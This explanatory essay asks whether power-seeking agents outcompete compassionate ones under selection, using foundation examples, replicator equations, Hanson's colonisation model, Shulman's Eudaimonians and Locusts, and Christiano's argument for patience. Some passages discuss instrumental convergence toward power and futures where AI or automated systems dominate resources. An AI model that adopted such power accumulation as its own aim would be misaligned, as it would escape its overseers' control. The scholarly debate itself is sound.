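# Do power-seeking agents outcompete compassionate ones?

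## The question and its terms

The debate over whether power-seeking agents outcompete compassionate ones is about what happens to agents that help others when they share a world with agents that build up their own resources. It draws on decision theory, game theory and the biology of natural selection, and the agents may be people, organisations, states, animals or machines. Suppose two charitable foundations each start with $100 million and earn 5 per cent a year after inflation. One spends its $5 million of income on aid every year, while the other reinvests everything. After fifty years the giving foundation still has $100 million and has paid out $250 million in aid, while the reinvesting foundation has about $1.15 billion and has helped nobody. The giver's share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to 8 per cent without it losing any money.

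People who compare power-seeking and compassionate agents often treat three questions as one: which agents gain influence under selection, what a rational compassionate agent would choose, and whether the resulting world is good.

The arithmetic above settles which of the two foundations gains influence under selection, because that depends on their growth rates, but what a foundation should choose is a question for decision theory. Suppose the giving foundation fights a disease that will die out within ten years whatever anyone does. Its trustees are right to spend now, even though they can foresee that their share of wealth will shrink, because they will have no use for that wealth once the disease is gone. If they care instead about poverty over the next three centuries, the same shrinking share may be a serious loss to them.

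The winners of a competition may not bring about a good future, even if they are compassionate. Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, explored scenarios in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every form of being that people care about. Compassionate agents could also win a contest so wasteful that they have few resources left to do good with. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value, unless people make serious and coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes. The essay argues that this does not necessarily make great futures very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but powered flight is common because designers aimed at it. On this view, how good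 the future is depends heavily on whether anyone with influence is aiming for a good one, which is one reason why people who study this question care so much about who gains influence.

### Agents, goals and power

A consequentialist agent chooses its actions by working back from the outcomes it wants. The word "consequentialist" also refers to ethical theories in which the rightness of an act depends on its results, but here it describes only a way of choosing, which even a thoroughly selfish agent can use. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes an imaginary organism that has no appetite but eats because it values reproduction and knows that it won't reproduce if it starves. If it learned that fatty food no longer helped it reproduce, it would stop eating fatty food, whereas an animal with an inborn taste for fat would carry on. Reproduction is this organism's final goal,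 which it wants for its own sake. Eating is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because eating leads to something else it wants.

Here, power means resources and influence, such as money, territory, trained staff, votes and a good reputation, that an agent can use for many different ends. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that power is useful for many values "almost by definition". Some philosophers reject the further claim, called instrumental convergence, that every agent therefore has good reason to seek power.

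A compassionate agent is one that values the welfare of others for its own sake. A shop that treats its customers well so that they will come back does not qualify. "Compassionate" therefore describes an agent's final goals, while "power-seeking" describes its behavior, so one agent can be both. The reinvesting foundation may be an example. Its accounts would look the same for fifty years whether its trustees intended to spend the whole $1.15 billion on the poor or to build a monument to the founder.

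Sorting agents by what they value and how far ahead they look gives four kinds, and a fifth kind needs its own row.

| What the agent values for its own sake | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The welfare of others | Short-term helper: spends its resources on help as they come in | Patient altruist: builds up power first in order to help more later |
| Its own ends, with no concern for others | Short-term power seeker: wants power now, or its immediate fruits | An agent that builds up power for some distant end of its own, such as a dynasty that will rule in three hundred years |
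| Growth itself | Pure expander | Pure expander |

The giving foundation behaves like a short-term helper. A politician who wants office only for the pleasure of holding it is a short-term power seeker. When people worry about how compassion fares in competition, they mostly compare these two, who differ in behaviour as well as values. If we instead compare the patient altruist with the dynasty-builder, the values differ but the behaviour is roughly the same, at least for a long while.

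The pure expander resembles the agents in the middle row in not caring about others, but unlike them it has nothing to use its power for. The dynasty-builder and the patient altruist both accumulate for the sake of something else, and sooner or later each must divert resources from growth to that end. A pure expander never has to, however far ahead it looks. Carl Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) gave the contrast its best-known form. Two civilisations begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" like to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The "Locusts" want only to expand their territory as fast as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or even negative welfare. Shulman asks how large an advantage the Locusts would have. One can accept that compassion is no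 disadvantage against the dynasty-builder and still doubt that the same holds against Locusts, so the table should keep the two opponents separate.

### The conditions for selection

Selection is the process by which faster-growing kinds of agent come to make up a larger share of a population. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it that others still cite. A population changes by natural selection while its members differ from one another, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

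Lewontin pointed out how little this list requires. It does not specify how traits are inherited, so they can pass through custom and teaching as well as genes. It applies to any entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, whether molecules, cells or whole populations. It also does not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than either can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, the foundations do not compete for grants or investments, but the giver's share still falls.

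The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has found problems with summaries of this kind, and two of these problems bear on the present question. The first concerns what agents must inherit. Lewontin's 1970 wording required fitness itself to be inherited, but *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) points out that a trait can spread without that. If tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's success from then on. Given the other conditions, parents and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations.

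His other difficulty concerns time. Imagine two types of organism, each of which splits into exactly two copies of itself. Type A splits after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, so a summary that counts offspring finds no difference between the types, and yet A takes over. To see how fast, one solves an equation for the daily growth factor λ of each type:

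1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x)

Here l(x) is the chance that an individual reaches age x, and m(x) is the number of offspring it has at that age. The equation reduces to 1 = 2/λ for A, so A doubles every day. It reduces to 1 = 2/λ² for B, so B grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, each day. If each type starts with one individual, there are 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B after ten days.

The foundations follow the same rule, with yearly factors of 1.05 and 1.00. In each period, the ratio between two kinds is multiplied by the ratio of their growth factors, so any steady gap, however small, eventually drives the slower kind's share towards zero, though this can take a long time. A foundation that grew at 4.9 per cent because it gave away a tenth of a percentage point of its return each year would need about 2,400 years to fall behind the pure reinvestor by ten to one. Anyone who argues that compassion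 must lose under selection therefore needs to show how much compassion slows growth and how long the same conditions last.

Inheritance is the condition that organisations meet least obviously. A foundation has no offspring, but it persists and grows, and its policy is inherited when next year's trustees follow this year's. If each new board chose its policy afresh, no kind of foundation would pull ahead for long. Meeting the three conditions makes selection among organisations possible, but does not show that it is strong. In 1970, Lewontin complained that biologists had a great deal of theory about selection among units other than individual organisms, but almost no direct evidence that it occurs. His complaint was about biology at the time and may not apply to firms and states.

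None of the conditions is about motives. In the case of the foundations, the policy of reinvestment spreads. The trustees' values spread with it only to the extent that those values lead to the policy and successors adopt them too.

### Two senses of altruism

Biologists who write that selection works against altruism are using the word in a special sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines behaviour as altruistic in this sense when it raises other organisms' reproductive fitness, or expected number of offspring, and lowers the organism's own, regardless of intentions. Sterile worker ants and bees leave no offspring and spend their lives raising the queen's, so they are altruists of the most extreme kind, though they presumably have no conscious thoughts about it.

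In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson distinguished this evolutionary altruism from psychological altruism, which means wanting others to do well for their own sake. Vervet monkeys, for example, call out when they see a predator, which warns their neighbours but draws the predator's attention to the caller. A monkey that called by reflex, with no concern for others, would be an evolutionary altruist but not a psychological one. If another monkey wanted its neighbours to live, but called only from a hollow tree where no predator could reach it, it would be a psychological altruist. It would not be an evolutionary one, because it would lose no fitness by calling.

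The standard argument that altruists lose is about evolutionary altruism. The encyclopedia entry illustrates it with a game in which organisms meet in pairs. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each, and two selfish organisms get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish organism gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. If a fraction p of the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, an altruist can expect 11p and a selfish organism 5 + 15p, which is larger for any p, so the altruists dwindle until none remain. If altruists meet only altruists, however, they get 11 each while the selfish organisms get 5, and the altruists win instead. In both cases the outcome depends on who loses fitness and who gains it, so the calculation would be the same for unthinking insects.

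We therefore cannot infer how compassionate agents will fare from a theorem about evolutionary altruists. If we measure fitness by growth instead of offspring, the short-term helper is an altruist in both the psychological and the evolutionary sense, because it wants others to do well and gives up growth to help them. A patient altruist has the same motive from the start but gives up no growth while it is still building power, so during that time it is an altruist only in the psychological sense.

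Inference in the other direction is no safer. Sober and Wilson also argued that evolutionary considerations support the existence of psychological altruism. *Sober & Wilson’s evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* recounts the philosopher Stephen Stich's reply that three of their four arguments are unconvincing on their own terms, and that the fourth overlooks findings in cognitive science and leaves defenders of egoism several answers. Sober and Wilson's distinction does not depend on these arguments, so it holds even if Stich is right.

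### Five positions

Writers on the question have taken five main positions.

- Competition removes compassion, because whatever an agent spends on others it does not spend on growth, and over time selection leaves the agents that spend least.
- A rational altruist who cares about the long run will foresee this and compete for power as hard as anyone, so that competition selects for patience and not for selfishness.
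- Some compassionate values stay at a disadvantage however patient their holders are, either because they include side constraints (rules against acts such as lying or killing that hold even when breaking them would bring a better outcome) or because the rival is a pure expander.
- Competition rewards cooperation, a view that Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, extends from living things to artificial agents that evolve.
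- Rationality alone does not recommend seeking power, since whether power is worth its price depends on what the agent wants and on the situation it is in.

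## The case that competition removes compassion

The argument that competition removes compassion is short enough to number.

1. Helping others uses up resources that the helper could have put towards growth.
2. Resources compound, so an agent that has less this year also earns less next year.
3. An agent's share of all resources rises if it grows faster than the average and falls if it grows more slowly.
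4. So for as long as the competition lasts, the share held by agents that help others shrinks towards nothing.

Step 3 has a standard mathematical form, the replicator equation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) credits to Taylor and Jonker (1978) and Zeeman (1979). Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, give its simplest version:

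dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to kind i, and fᵢ is that kind's fitness, which for our purposes means its growth rate. f̄ is the population's average growth rate, with each kind weighted by its share. A kind gains share when it grows faster than the average and loses share when it grows more slowly. Its share changes faster when its growth rate is further from the average and when its share is already larger.

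Suppose a short-term helper and a power seeker each start with 100 units and earn 5 per cent a year. Each year the helper gives away 2 per cent of what it held when the year began, so it grows at 3 per cent. At the start, the average growth rate is 4 per cent, and the equation gives a change in the helper's share of 0.5 × (3 − 4), a loss of half a percentage point a year.

| Year | Power seeker's holdings | Helper's holdings | Helper's share of the total |
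|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 | 1,147 | 438 | 28% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 1,922 | 13% |
| 200 | 1.73 million | 36,936 | 2% |
| 300 | 227 million | 709,851 | 0.3% |

Over the first hundred years, the helper gives away about 1,215 units but ends up 11,228 units behind. Most of the difference is growth the gifts would have earned if the helper had kept them, which is why step 2 matters so much.

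Like the giving foundation, the helper has a shrinking share of the total, but its holdings keep growing. If nobody threatens them, it can do more good each year than the last. A falling share means falling holdings only when the total stops growing, as it must when agents divide a fixed stock of land or stars. This may be why so many versions of the argument are about settling space.

### What the arithmetic assumes

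The argument depends mostly on the assumption in step 1 that help brings the helper no return. Suppose instead that half the value of each gift comes back within the year as trade, loyalty or favours. The helper then grows at 4 per cent a year, and after a hundred years it has about 5,050 units, or 28 per cent of the total. If the full value comes back, the helper doesn't fall behind. The return can also be slow. A gift that brought in 5 per cent of its value every year forever would be as good as any other investment open to the helper.

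How often helping others leaves the helper better off is an empirical question, and people who think competition rewards cooperation believe it often does. But a compassionate agent will presumably also want to help those who can never help it in return, such as wild animals or people not yet born. If only some help benefits the helper, selection favours agents that give that help and no other. So a pessimist can accept that kindness is often rewarded and still expect unrewarded kindness to disappear.

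In some models, the helper also strengthens its rivals. The game described earlier, in which altruists dwindle if pairs form at random, is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the replicator equation to such games without specifying whether the losing cooperators have fewer offspring or switch to the more successful strategy, because the distinction makes little difference at this level of abstraction.

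Tarnita and Traulsen object to how freely researchers apply this result. The replicator equation assumes that the game alone makes one kind grow faster than another. Kinds may also differ in their intrinsic growth rate, the rate at which they would grow when rare and without any interactions. If they do, and the population cannot grow without limit, the equation no longer predicts which kinds survive. In one of the paper's examples, cooperators die out when both kinds have the same intrinsic growth rate, but coexist with defectors when their rate is one and a half times the defectors' rate. Solving the equations with those numbers gives a stable population in which about 18 per cent are cooperators.

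A compassionate organisation that gained nothing from helping others could still survive if it had some other advantage, such as wasting less money than its rivals. The pessimist can answer that a selfish rival might be just as thrifty. That reply is fair when the advantage has nothing to do with compassion, but weaker when compassion produces the advantage, for example because people work harder for a cause they believe in.

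### Hanson's frontier

The economist Robin Hanson gave the argument its most detailed model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), where he wanted to replace intuitive theories about alien societies with formal economics. His model goes against the view, common among astronomers who had speculated about such societies, that selection would favour the peaceful ones. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive its limits, and that the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Carl Sagan and William Newman reasoned that aggressive societies would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could colonise much.

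In the model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. Each colony chooses how long to grow before it launches, how fast and how sturdy to make its seeds, and how far to send them. Dust and cosmic rays destroy some seeds on the way. The number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next region is

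G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony has accumulated by launch, less the fixed cost of its launching facility, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight.

Suppose that colonies at the front of the expansion each have two surviving daughters on average. Some of them could then launch a little earlier, or send their seeds a little further, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This can continue until the front moves at the highest speed compatible with G = 1, meaning that on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony.

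This competition selects strongly against compassion. Suppose each colony at the front launches 1,000 seeds, of which one survives on average. A colony that uses a tenth of its resources to make its inhabitants happy can launch only 900, assuming the number of seeds is proportional to the resources left for launching. If its descendants launch at the same pace and also use a tenth of their resources this way, their expected number falls by a tenth with each hop, to about 0.5% of the original number after fifty hops. They could make up the missing seeds by waiting longer before each launch, but then they would fall behind the front.

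Hanson concluded that colonists at the front would come to value mainly "whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". He compared them to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Most of the colonised volume would eventually lie far behind the front, but he did not expect gentler societies to flourish there. If colonists who fell behind kept their ancestors' preferences, they would hurry after the front instead of staying to build something that lasts.

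In his model, once the wave has settled into a steady shape, its colonists have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with it. They value a seed by its position relative to the wave, so a seed in the same relative position is worth as much to them in ten thousand years as it is today. Selection at the frontier thus leaves them patient but removes any use they might have had for resources apart from expansion. In this respect they look much more like pure expanders than like short-term power seekers.

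Hanson says this outcome requires that colonists' values vary or mutate enough, that colonies be free to act on them, and that the process run long enough for selection to dominate. He assumes unchanging technology and neglects the possibility that colonies far behind the front might coordinate or establish property rights. He also admits that a slower wave of colonists with quite different preferences could follow the first and live on what it left. He calculates that a second wave from the same origin, moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would cover about half the volume. Those later colonists could be kind under his model, although selection would also act at the front of their wave.

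In a mailing-list discussion that year, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, which might leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson's reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), doubted that this would last very long but said it would take a model to find out. The number of hops also matters. *Space races*, a later paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so pass through many generations, which gives selection many opportunities to act. It also describes an alternative in which settlers travel very long distances and need only a few generations. With three hops instead of fifty, the generous colony above would still have 73 per cent of its expected descendants at the front.

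Hanson later put more weight on coordination. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. These personalities range from those who strip their surroundings as fast as possible to those who prefer sustainable development. In his view, biologists can predict so much from selection because creatures coordinate only locally, within a body or a tribe.

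### Losing what everyone values

Hanson's colonists race for empty territory, but Bostrom's 2004 paper on human evolution describes two ways similar pressures could arise in a settled economy. In one, people copy their minds onto computers, then find it cheaper to hand over one mental function after another to specialised modules. The economy keeps growing but eventually contains no conscious beings. In the other, conscious beings survive but give up humour, love, art and play, because rivals who spend no time on these things are more productive. Bostrom suggested that we do these things because they increased our ancestors' fitness, for example by showing off their qualities to potential mates, and that they may not always increase fitness.

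Compassion is one of several things at risk in these scenarios. Like a sense of humour, it is vulnerable because it takes up time and resources. The economy without conscious beings is arguably worse than a world of ruthless people, because it would contain nobody to be compassionate towards.

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) made this argument popular. Alexander uses the name of Moloch, a god to whom parents were said to sacrifice their children, for the forces that push competitors into outcomes they all dislike. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would make $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out their own profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the farmers run one, each makes $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off makes $999, while the others drop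 to $699. The others then have reason to switch theirs off too, and the lake ends up as dirty as before.

*Notes From Moloch* quotes his general claim that in a competition for some X, a chance arises "to throw some other value under the bus for improved X". Those who take the chance prosper and the rest die out. Eventually the competitors' relative positions are about the same as before, but they have lost the other value.

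This mechanism differs from the one in the two-agent example because the fish farmers all end up poorer, whereas the power seeker ends up rich. It also works faster, since small differences don't need to compound. The farmers could all care about the lake and still ruin it, because a farmer who cannot survive on $699 has to give up either his filter or his farm. If compassion disappears in this way, it may disappear from agents' behavior long before they stop caring.

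*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that niceness can triumph if the assumptions change slightly, for example if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. Whether that is enough depends on how much a person gains by acting selfishly and how much that harms others. A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farms $1 each. He will leave it on only if he values a dollar of someone else's profit at least 30 per cent as much as a dollar of his own. At 5 per cent, he would switch it off unless each farm's waste did about six times as much damage.

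Mild altruism can therefore solve some problems of this kind but not others. It is less effective against selection, because a farmer who switches off his filter still earns more than neighbours who leave theirs on, whatever their reasons. If farmers use their profits to buy more farms, the least scrupulous will own a growing share of the lake.

### The Grabby Values Selection Thesis

Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, turned Hanson's idea into a general claim about values. Some values favour expansion more than others, so all else equal, we should expect the civilisations or artificial agents that control the most resources to hold the values that most favour "grabbing" territory. An agent that values spreading for its own sake will probably colonise more, or more efficiently, than one that hates the thought of polluting space.

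Buhler separates selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. Within a civilisation, the agents whose values best suit survival, replication and expansion gradually gain control of more of its resources. Between civilisations, those with more expansionist values take more territory. He thinks selection within a civilisation matters far more, because it has much more variety to select from. The exception is an early value lock-in, after which nothing can displace the ruling values. If this stops selection within a civilisation before it has got far, only selection between civilisations remains.

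He calls the thesis "trivially true" because it assumes only that values differ in how much they favour expansion and that agents who favour it more will expand more. Neither assumption specifies how large the difference is, and a small one can take many centuries to matter, as with the foundation that gave away a tenth of a percentage point of its return.

Buhler sees reasons to think the effect could be either strong or weak. Advanced AI could make selection within a civilisation much faster and stronger. He also borrows Hanson's idea that we live in a "dream time", when many people have the unusual luxury of valuing and believing almost anything they like. Agents in a civilisation straining to colonise space probably won't have that luxury.

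Buhler takes most seriously the counterargument that agents with less grabby values could colonise first, to avoid falling behind, and pursue what they value afterwards. If most agents did this, selection would do little to favour grabbier values. Carl Shulman made a similar argument in reply to Hanson, which Buhler finds thought-provoking but "far from unassailable". Buhler ends up quite uncertain and suspects that the answer depends on which values one compares.

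A commenter on the essay thought that selection between civilisations was extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak. The commenter argued that selection for grabby values seems to require many diverse agents competing over a long period, with the more successful ones reproducing more or gaining more influence. In the commenter's view, the people now trying to control the most advanced AI are grabbier than average, but not drastically so, and a government takeover of their projects could reverse even that difference. Another commenter doubted that there is much selection between civilisations because, if good enough engines exist, slightly and extremely grabby civilisations would all spread at close to the speed of light.

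Buhler answered the point about rivals by imagining a future without early lock-in, in which powerful AI helps competing groups in proportion to their size. "Pure grabbers" value expansion more or less for its own sake, while "safe grabbers" accept it only if it is done safely. If the two groups race separately, he expects the pure grabbers to win. If the safe grabbers join the pure grabbers' project to make it safer, they slow it down and gradually lose their places in it. The few who keep both their places and their values don't push very hard for safety. He agreed that such selection is fairly weak on Earth today, and said that the race for space has not begun.

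His answer shows how selection could work once such a race has begun, but it assumes that the two groups will keep competing for a long time, which the commenter doubted. This assumption matters a lot, because if the competition in the two-agent example had ended after ten years, the helper would still have had 45 per cent of the total.

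## The case that far-sighted altruists will compete for power too

The helper in the two-agent example falls behind because it gives money away while the competition is still running. A compassionate agent that foresees this can keep its money and give later.

Suppose a patient altruist joins the example. It starts with 100 units and earns 5 per cent a year like the other two, but gives nothing for a hundred years. It then holds 13,150 units, as many as the power seeker. The helper has given about 1,215 units by then and holds 1,922. Even if it gives away everything it has left, its gifts total about 3,137 units, less than a quarter of what the patient altruist can give.

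If these three make up the whole population, the helper's share falls from a third to 7 per cent, and the other two end up with about 47 per cent each. The replicator equation includes growth rates but not motives, so it doesn't distinguish the patient altruist from the power seeker. Someone who measured compassion by counting gifts would think it had almost died out, even though the patient altruist owns nearly half of everything.

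The comparison favours the patient altruist because it ignores what early gifts might lead to. Suppose the recipients could turn each gift into benefits that grew by 5 per cent a year, perhaps by educating children who then earned more and educated their own. The helper's 1,215 units would have grown to 11,228, and the two altruists would have done equally well. The patient altruist could also lose its money during the century, or undergo value drift, meaning a change in its aims that it would not have endorsed at the start. With the original numbers, it still gives more on average if it has at least a 24 per cent chance of reaching year 100 with its money and aims intact, even if the helper runs no such risk.

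It is harder to say when the patient altruist should stop waiting. Once it starts to give away 2 per cent a year, its share falls just as the helper's did. If it waits until year 200 instead, it will have 1.73 million units and the same reason to wait longer. If it always acts on that reason, it will never help anybody. So the case for patience is strongest when the competition has an end, as it does in Carl Shulman's thought experiment about settling space.

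### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with happy people, would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, who want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can travel at nearly the maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available to them, and only then use their resources to create welfare. If the Locusts were bound to capture nearly everything, people could do little to prevent it. But if the two sides split the accessible universe evenly and neither wasted its share, the outcome could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

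The Eudaimonians' probes would still have to carry instructions to create welfare later, and Shulman estimated how much data these would add. He assumed that both sides would use Von Neumann probes, machines that land at a star, build copies of themselves and send the copies on. Each probe would already need perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data for its star charts, its technical knowledge and the AI that guides it. The welfare instructions might add one part in a billion. They could describe in detail what to build, or just require the probes to obey further orders that travel behind the frontier.

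The store may be a tiny part of the probe's mass compared with the engines, the fuel and the equipment for building more probes. Shulman therefore suggested that the extra instructions might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts. At close to the speed of light, they would arrive about four days late. Meteorite impacts and chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

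One part in a trillion is a guess about machines that nobody has built, but the argument can hold even if the guess is far too low. If the true penalty were one part in a million, the Eudaimonians would finish the same journey 10,000 light-years behind, which is about a tenth of the width of our galaxy. The generous colony in the discussion of Hanson's model did badly because it gave up a tenth of its resources at every stop. A colony that gave up a trillionth each time would lose about one part in 20 billion over fifty hops.

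In a universe with endless free territory, even this penalty would be too large. If the two civilisations started ten light-years apart, the Eudaimonians would have fallen behind by that same distance after 10 trillion light-years of travel. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead. They would have surrounded the Eudaimonians and taken virtually everything except perhaps a sphere billions of light-years across.

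They do not have that much room in our universe. Because it is expanding, more distant galaxies recede from us faster, and probes could reach only those within several billion light-years. The race therefore ends before the lag can grow large. This limit also settles when a patient altruist should stop, because waiting gains it nothing once there is no territory left to win.

Shulman accepted that the race could be wasteful. Hanson had feared that colonists would burn vast resources for tiny gains in speed, for instance by taking whole solar systems apart to build rockets with almost no chance of reaching the frontier. Where such efforts noticeably increased speed, the Eudaimonians would make them too, because more territory now means more worthwhile lives later. But extra speed is worth less as free territory runs out, so the Eudaimonians would cut back well before the race ended and would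 have no reason to burn the last stars they colonised.

Hanson's result also required colonists' values to vary or mutate enough for selection to work on them. Shulman replied that machines can resist mutation much better than animals. A probe can compare several copies of its instructions and use error-correcting codes to repair damage, which would make important changes many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. If he is right, a lineage of Eudaimonian probes will rarely produce a faster-growing strain that has lost its original values.

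In a comment on the post, Hanson agreed that the strategy could work for those who controlled much of the initial frontier. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use their stars for other purposes only after these had fallen too far behind the frontier to matter. He added that this "does require a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. In his view, people need foresight only when they write the instructions, and do not have to resist temptation for billions of years afterwards.

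Another commenter doubted that anyone would write such instructions, since they would bring the builders no personal benefit and pure replicators would be easier to make. Shulman thought that launching the first probes would take a huge mobilisation of resources, and that Locusts are not an exciting cause to rally people around. Probes that eventually do something people value could attract more support. This suggests that the Eudaimonians might have an advantage at the start, unless a small group could afford to launch its own probes without broad support.

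The same commenter asked whether the Eudaimonians could keep the stars they captured or would have to use everything for defence. Shulman pointed to the great distances between stars. He conceded that the need for defence might rule out very slow plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years to make better use of it. But colonists who feared an attack could still use up their resources quickly by running computations. They would get less out of each star than they had hoped, though more than if they left it to the Locusts.

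### Why selection might favour patience

In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) made a more general argument that altruistic values will probably have more influence in the future. He thought that evolution does not favour self-interest at all, contrary to the common view that natural selection gradually strips away empathy and leaves only self-interest.

Christiano imagines two people who care about the distant future. One wants to fill the universe with happy people, and the other wants to fill it with copies of himself. Christiano argues that the first will not devote herself to making people happy while the second expands unchecked. She will gather resources as he does, or work with others to stop him, so that she keeps a reasonable share to spend later. This argument relies on instrumental convergence, since both people have reason to survive, acquire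 resources and defend themselves despite their different goals. If they act on those reasons equally well, selection will not favor either of them.

This does not fit the historical record very well, and Christiano gave two explanations. The first is that animals do not choose their actions by working back from distant outcomes. A rabbit does not breed because it wants there to be rabbits in ten thousand years. Evolution could not produce animals that reason this way, so the animals that succeeded were those with drives to multiply and gather resources. Organisations seem to behave similarly. Those that value expansion for its own sake can pursue it aggressively, while those that see it only as a means find it much harder to pursue without compromising their values.

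His second explanation is that people and organisations copy their values badly. Parents can't simply pass their values on to their children, even if they would like to. A foundation that wants to grow has to hire staff, who slowly shift its values back towards those of the people available for hire. Selection can act only on traits that each generation reliably passes to the next, and someone who built up power to help people in a thousand years would have no reliable way to pass on both the power and that goal.

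Christiano thought that machine intelligence might remove both limits. If each generation could directly control the values of the next, the people who cared most about the future would have the most effect on it. He concluded that natural selection selects for patience. In his examples, more patient investors eventually accumulate much of the wealth, and people who care more about the future may have more children to influence it. Those who care what government will look like in a hundred years will use their political influence for that, instead of trying to win victories today.

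On this view, agents who act on preferences about the near future lose influence, whether those preferences are kind or selfish. A politician who uses up his influence on the pleasures of office falls behind just as the short-term helper does. The power seeker in the numerical example keeps up only because it never spends anything. Christiano thought this picture was reasonably robust, though he would not have been very surprised if something blocked this kind of selection indefinitely.

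Hanson's model also produced patient colonists, but they came to value little except staying at the frontier. Hanson and Christiano disagree about whether agents keep their final goals as they compete. If values mutate and selection acts over many generations, agents that lose their distant purpose pull ahead because they no longer have to set anything aside for it. If agents copy their values accurately, those who want power as a means can match those who want it for its own sake for as long as both are accumulating it. Christiano's argument therefore depends on accurate copying as well as foresight.

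### From patience to altruism

Selection for patience does not by itself favour compassion, because someone who wants to build a dynasty can be as patient as an altruist. Christiano's optimism also depends on a claim about what people's long-term preferences are like now.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the influence in a society serves people's near-term interests, 6 per cent serves their benevolent hopes for the distant future, and 4 per cent serves selfish or dynastic plans for it. If the near-term part disappears and the other two keep their relative sizes, benevolent hopes end up with 60 per cent of the influence. They gain because most selfishness was short-sighted, not because selection favours them over selfish or dynastic plans. If the starting shares were instead 1 per cent benevolent and 9 per cent selfish or dynastic, the same process would leave the selfish or dynastic plans with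 90 per cent.

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano offered several observations supporting a favourable mix. People seem to make more praiseworthy judgements when they think about the far future, even when nobody holds them to account. They mostly endorse what they would want after further reflection, and dislike attempts to lock in hasty values. People who care especially about their own nation or family still tend to respect fairness, and rarely want a large fraction of civilisation's resources for themselves. People's concern also seems to become more universal as they meet their basic needs and take more considerations into account.

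These are impressions, and Christiano said he was not very well equipped to answer what was really an empirical question. He drew mostly on academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical even of people who think about the future. What people say they want for the far future can also differ from what they would do with power over it, because they can express concern for people a thousand years from now without giving anything up.

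From these observations he estimated that if people bargained successfully, a future shaped by everyone's long-term preferences would be perhaps a tenth as good, by his own values, as a future shaped by those values. He thought it probably wouldn't be as little as a thousandth as good. He called this "only modestly" worse because he was comparing it with futures that could contain almost nothing of value, for example because automated systems that experience nothing use nearly all the resources.

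He suspected that agents with explicitly altruistic preferences would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of the resources, so he did not think they would need to control most of the future for it to go well. Self-interested people may build a good world for themselves, but they have little reason to create as many happy people as they could, or to ensure that new generations can enjoy life. This argument depends on his view that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, which not every compassionate person shares.

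Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, broke the argument into three premises. The first is that people who care strongly about the future will have relatively more influence over it than people who do not. The second is that their values are, on the whole, only modestly worse than Christiano's. The third is that if both are true, the future will be good by Christiano's standards. Crawford also used the replicator equation to model a favourable case, in which far-sighted people who share Christiano's values start as 1 per cent of the population and everyone else is short-sighted. If the far-sighted group's propagation rate is 50 per cent higher over a year, the group makes up 10 per cent of the population within five years and 60 per cent within ten.

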